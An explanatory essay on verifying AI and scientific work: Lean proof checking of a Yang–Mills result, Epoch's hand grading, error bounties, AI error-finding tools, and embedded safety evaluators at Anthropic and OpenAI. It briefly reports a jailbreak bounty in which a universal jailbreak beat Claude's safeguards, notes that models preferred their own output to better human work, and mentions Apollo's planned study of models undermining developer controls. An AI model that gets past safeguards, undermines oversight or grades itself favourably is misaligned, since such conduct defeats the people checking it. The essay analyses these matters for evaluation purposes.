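Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check it. A small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and previously checked results. It applies the same test however long the proof is and however famous its author.

But Lean can't check whether a definition means what its name suggests. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a file defined a "prime" as any whole number above 1, the proof would take one line, because every even number *n* above 2 equals 2 + (*n* − 2). Lean would accept the proof because it is valid under that definition, but it wouldn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

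That mistake is much harder to see in a long file about quantum physics than in one line. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof, checked in Lean, that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Here, "exists" means that the theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Five outside experts reviewed the proof and accepted it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that, for such a problem, a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced."

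The experts therefore compared the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones, and the Lean version with the ordinary written one. They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Someone who downloaded the file and ran Lean would have found neither problem, because Lean doesn't check whether the theorem is the right one to prove or whether earlier work is credited.

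The main complaint about this review was its secrecy. The committee kept OpenAI's material private while it worked, and *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) describes pressure from mathematicians to release it. The Lean proof came out on 10 November, about two weeks after the announcement, following what *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) calls weeks of frustration. The 1,147-page written proof was not released with it.

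Douglas and colleagues reply that the problems they found justify a short, fixed delay, so that readers get the proof together with an explanation of what it establishes. They concede that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies. On 25 November they released everything they still held, marked as unassessed, and promised that, until physicists had discussed the question, they would not delay further releases.

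Thousands of mathematicians might have spotted the weak theorem sooner than five people did, but before then many others would have taken "checked in Lean" to mean "correct". A deadline set by someone else would limit the delay and still allow the review.

The other difficulty is that few people can do this work. The committee has received several other submissions on Yang–Mills theory and can't promise to review them all. The experts can at least concentrate on the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof, instead of checking every step.

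### Grading by people who do the work

Most AI output has no formal proof, so someone has to judge whether it is good enough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that they hold the models to the standards they expect of people. Ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models to score well on them.

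In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each averaged 65% on these tasks. They were also close on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee reports index scores of 166 and 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

The hand grades then diverged. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two new models roughly tied on the index. Anyone choosing between them by the index would have missed a large difference in how well they did Epoch's work.

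But not everyone does the same work as Epoch. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, built a test called GDPx from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they consider it bad at software engineering. The 17 points are therefore weak evidence about which model is better in general.

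Hand grading is more useful for finding what goes wrong. None of the six models Hong tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, a result that doesn't depend on how the models rank against each other. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let a model grade itself.

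This kind of grading is slow and expensive, and graders can favour certain models. Hiding which model produced each piece of work would help reduce that bias. The cost is harder to avoid, but a company about to hand a job over to AI needs to know how well the AI does it, and the company's own staff are best able to judge.

### Paying people to find errors

Epoch's staff grade AI work as part of their jobs, but scientists who check a published paper usually get nothing for it and may make an enemy. In 2024, Malte Elson and colleagues at the University of Bern started ERROR, a program that pays specialists to check influential papers, beginning with psychology and related fields.

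A reviewer gets up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper and up to 2,500 more for errors, depending on how serious they are. The paper's authors get 250 francs for cooperating, and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones. A paper with a serious error can therefore cost the program up to 3,750 francs. Its budget of 250,000 francs for 100 papers allows an average of 2,500 per paper.

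Elson reported in *Nature* in May 2024 that the program had sought authors' consent to review almost 60 papers and had received it for 13. The first completed review found only minor errors. One review is far too little to show how well the method works. The need for consent also biases the results, because authors who suspect a problem in their data have a reason to decline, so the papers in the program are probably better than average.

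Software companies have much more experience with paying people to find errors. Microsoft paid 345 security researchers $13.8 million in the year to June 2023 through its bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. A company can offer bounties without anyone else's consent, and they reach people it would never have thought to hire.

A bounty that Anthropic ran in 2024 is a good example of how little silence can prove. The company offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method of getting a protected version of Claude to answer all ten forbidden questions on a list. It reported that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying and that nobody succeeded. In February 2025 it let anyone attack a revised version, and within a week four people had beaten all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had made the revised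 version less likely to refuse harmless questions, which may have made it easier to break. Still, anyone who took the first result as proof of safety would have been too confident about the second system.

Bounties attract false alarms too, because sending in a doubtful report takes almost no effort and might earn money. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, ended the project's bounty in January 2026. He wrote that fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 described a real security flaw. Many of the others were AI-written nonsense that volunteers still had to read.

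ERROR reduces this problem by paying reviewers for their time, even when they find nothing. The fee also makes a clean result stronger evidence that a paper has no serious flaw. Suppose a paper has a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and a paid specialist would find such a flaw 60% of the time. Under the formula for silence, a clean review lowers the chance of a flaw to 15%. If a bounty attracted so little attention that a flaw had only a 10% chance of being found, the absence of reports would lower it only to 28%.

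### How good are AI tools at finding errors?

In October 2024, news outlets warned about toxic flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. The study behind the warning had multiplied a safe limit of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight by 60 kilograms and got 42,000 instead of 420,000. That made people's exposure look close to the limit when it was less than a tenth of the limit. Reviewers and journalists missed the error for about two months, although anyone with the paper could have caught it by redoing the multiplication.

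OpenAI's o1 model found the mistake when a user simply asked it to check the paper's mathematics. The user already knew there was something to find, so this wasn't a fair test. Better tests gave very different results:

| Test | Share of known errors found | Share of objections that were right |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT (2025), OpenAI's o3 | 21% of 91 | 6% |
| *To Err Is Human* (2025), a checker that used GPT-5 | – | 83% of 316 |
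| Litvak (2026), GPT-5.5 | 71% of 100 | At least 14% |

The last column varies so much partly because the researchers counted differently. SPOT used 83 papers with errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and it counted any objection that didn't match one of those errors as wrong, even though the papers may have contained other mistakes. The 14% for Litvak's study is a minimum for the same reason. For *To Err Is Human*, people judged each objection and confirmed 263 of the 316, or 83%. That is the best guide to how often a good checker is right, but it leaves out the errors the checker missed, because the study started from the checker's own objections.

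Even a fairly accurate tool can create a lot of work. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers. If a person needs ten minutes to judge each comment, checking them all takes about eight and a half hours per paper, longer than many reviewers spend on an entire review.

Checking tools are much easier to use when they provide proof of the errors they report. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems searched real software for planted security flaws. Together they found 54, more than three-quarters of the total, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A system could support a report with an input that crashed the program, so nobody had to judge whether the report sounded convincing.

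A knowledgeable user can do some of the same filtering. The year before Stenberg ended curl's bounty, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent him a list of possible bugs found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. Stenberg welcomed the list, so his objection was evidently to AI reports that the senders hadn't checked.

### Evaluators inside the companies

None of these methods works on records that a company keeps private. Outside testers used to get access mainly to finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an AI safety organization, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

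In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish information that would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require redactions.

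METR's first report from this work was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

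In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the company was less sure in the private version, where it called a speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but Anthropic had a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. An outsider with only the public report could hardly have made that argument.

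The public still has to take much of it on trust. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he suggests that Congress ask for the full version.

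OpenAI's program is more restrictive. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own subject.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo's terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and statements Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

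| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first report | Six weeks | Four months |
| Access | Internal data, tools and staff interviews | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Selected models, training records and staff |
| Payment from the company | None, apart from free AI use | None, apart from computing and workspace | Unknown |
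| Limits on publication | Company can redact non-public information | Company can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private | Company can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can reveal | That redactions occurred and whether they mattered | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions | The limits of its work and how redactions affect it |

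Two of OpenAI's restrictions are especially awkward. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish what it finds, even though the public has no other way to learn about such models. However, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

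Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for such assessments yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

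Evaluators may also go easy on a company they depend on. METR and Transluce take no fee, which helps, but they still need OpenAI to invite them back, and OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly turned down.

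The best protection so far has been the right to complain in public. Apollo had planned to study four areas, including whether models tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use. In early December, it said that OpenAI had narrowed the project. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization.

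EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If Meinke is right and Apollo finds nothing wrong, its report will provide some evidence about that part of one model's training, but almost none about how OpenAI's models behave when the company's staff use them.
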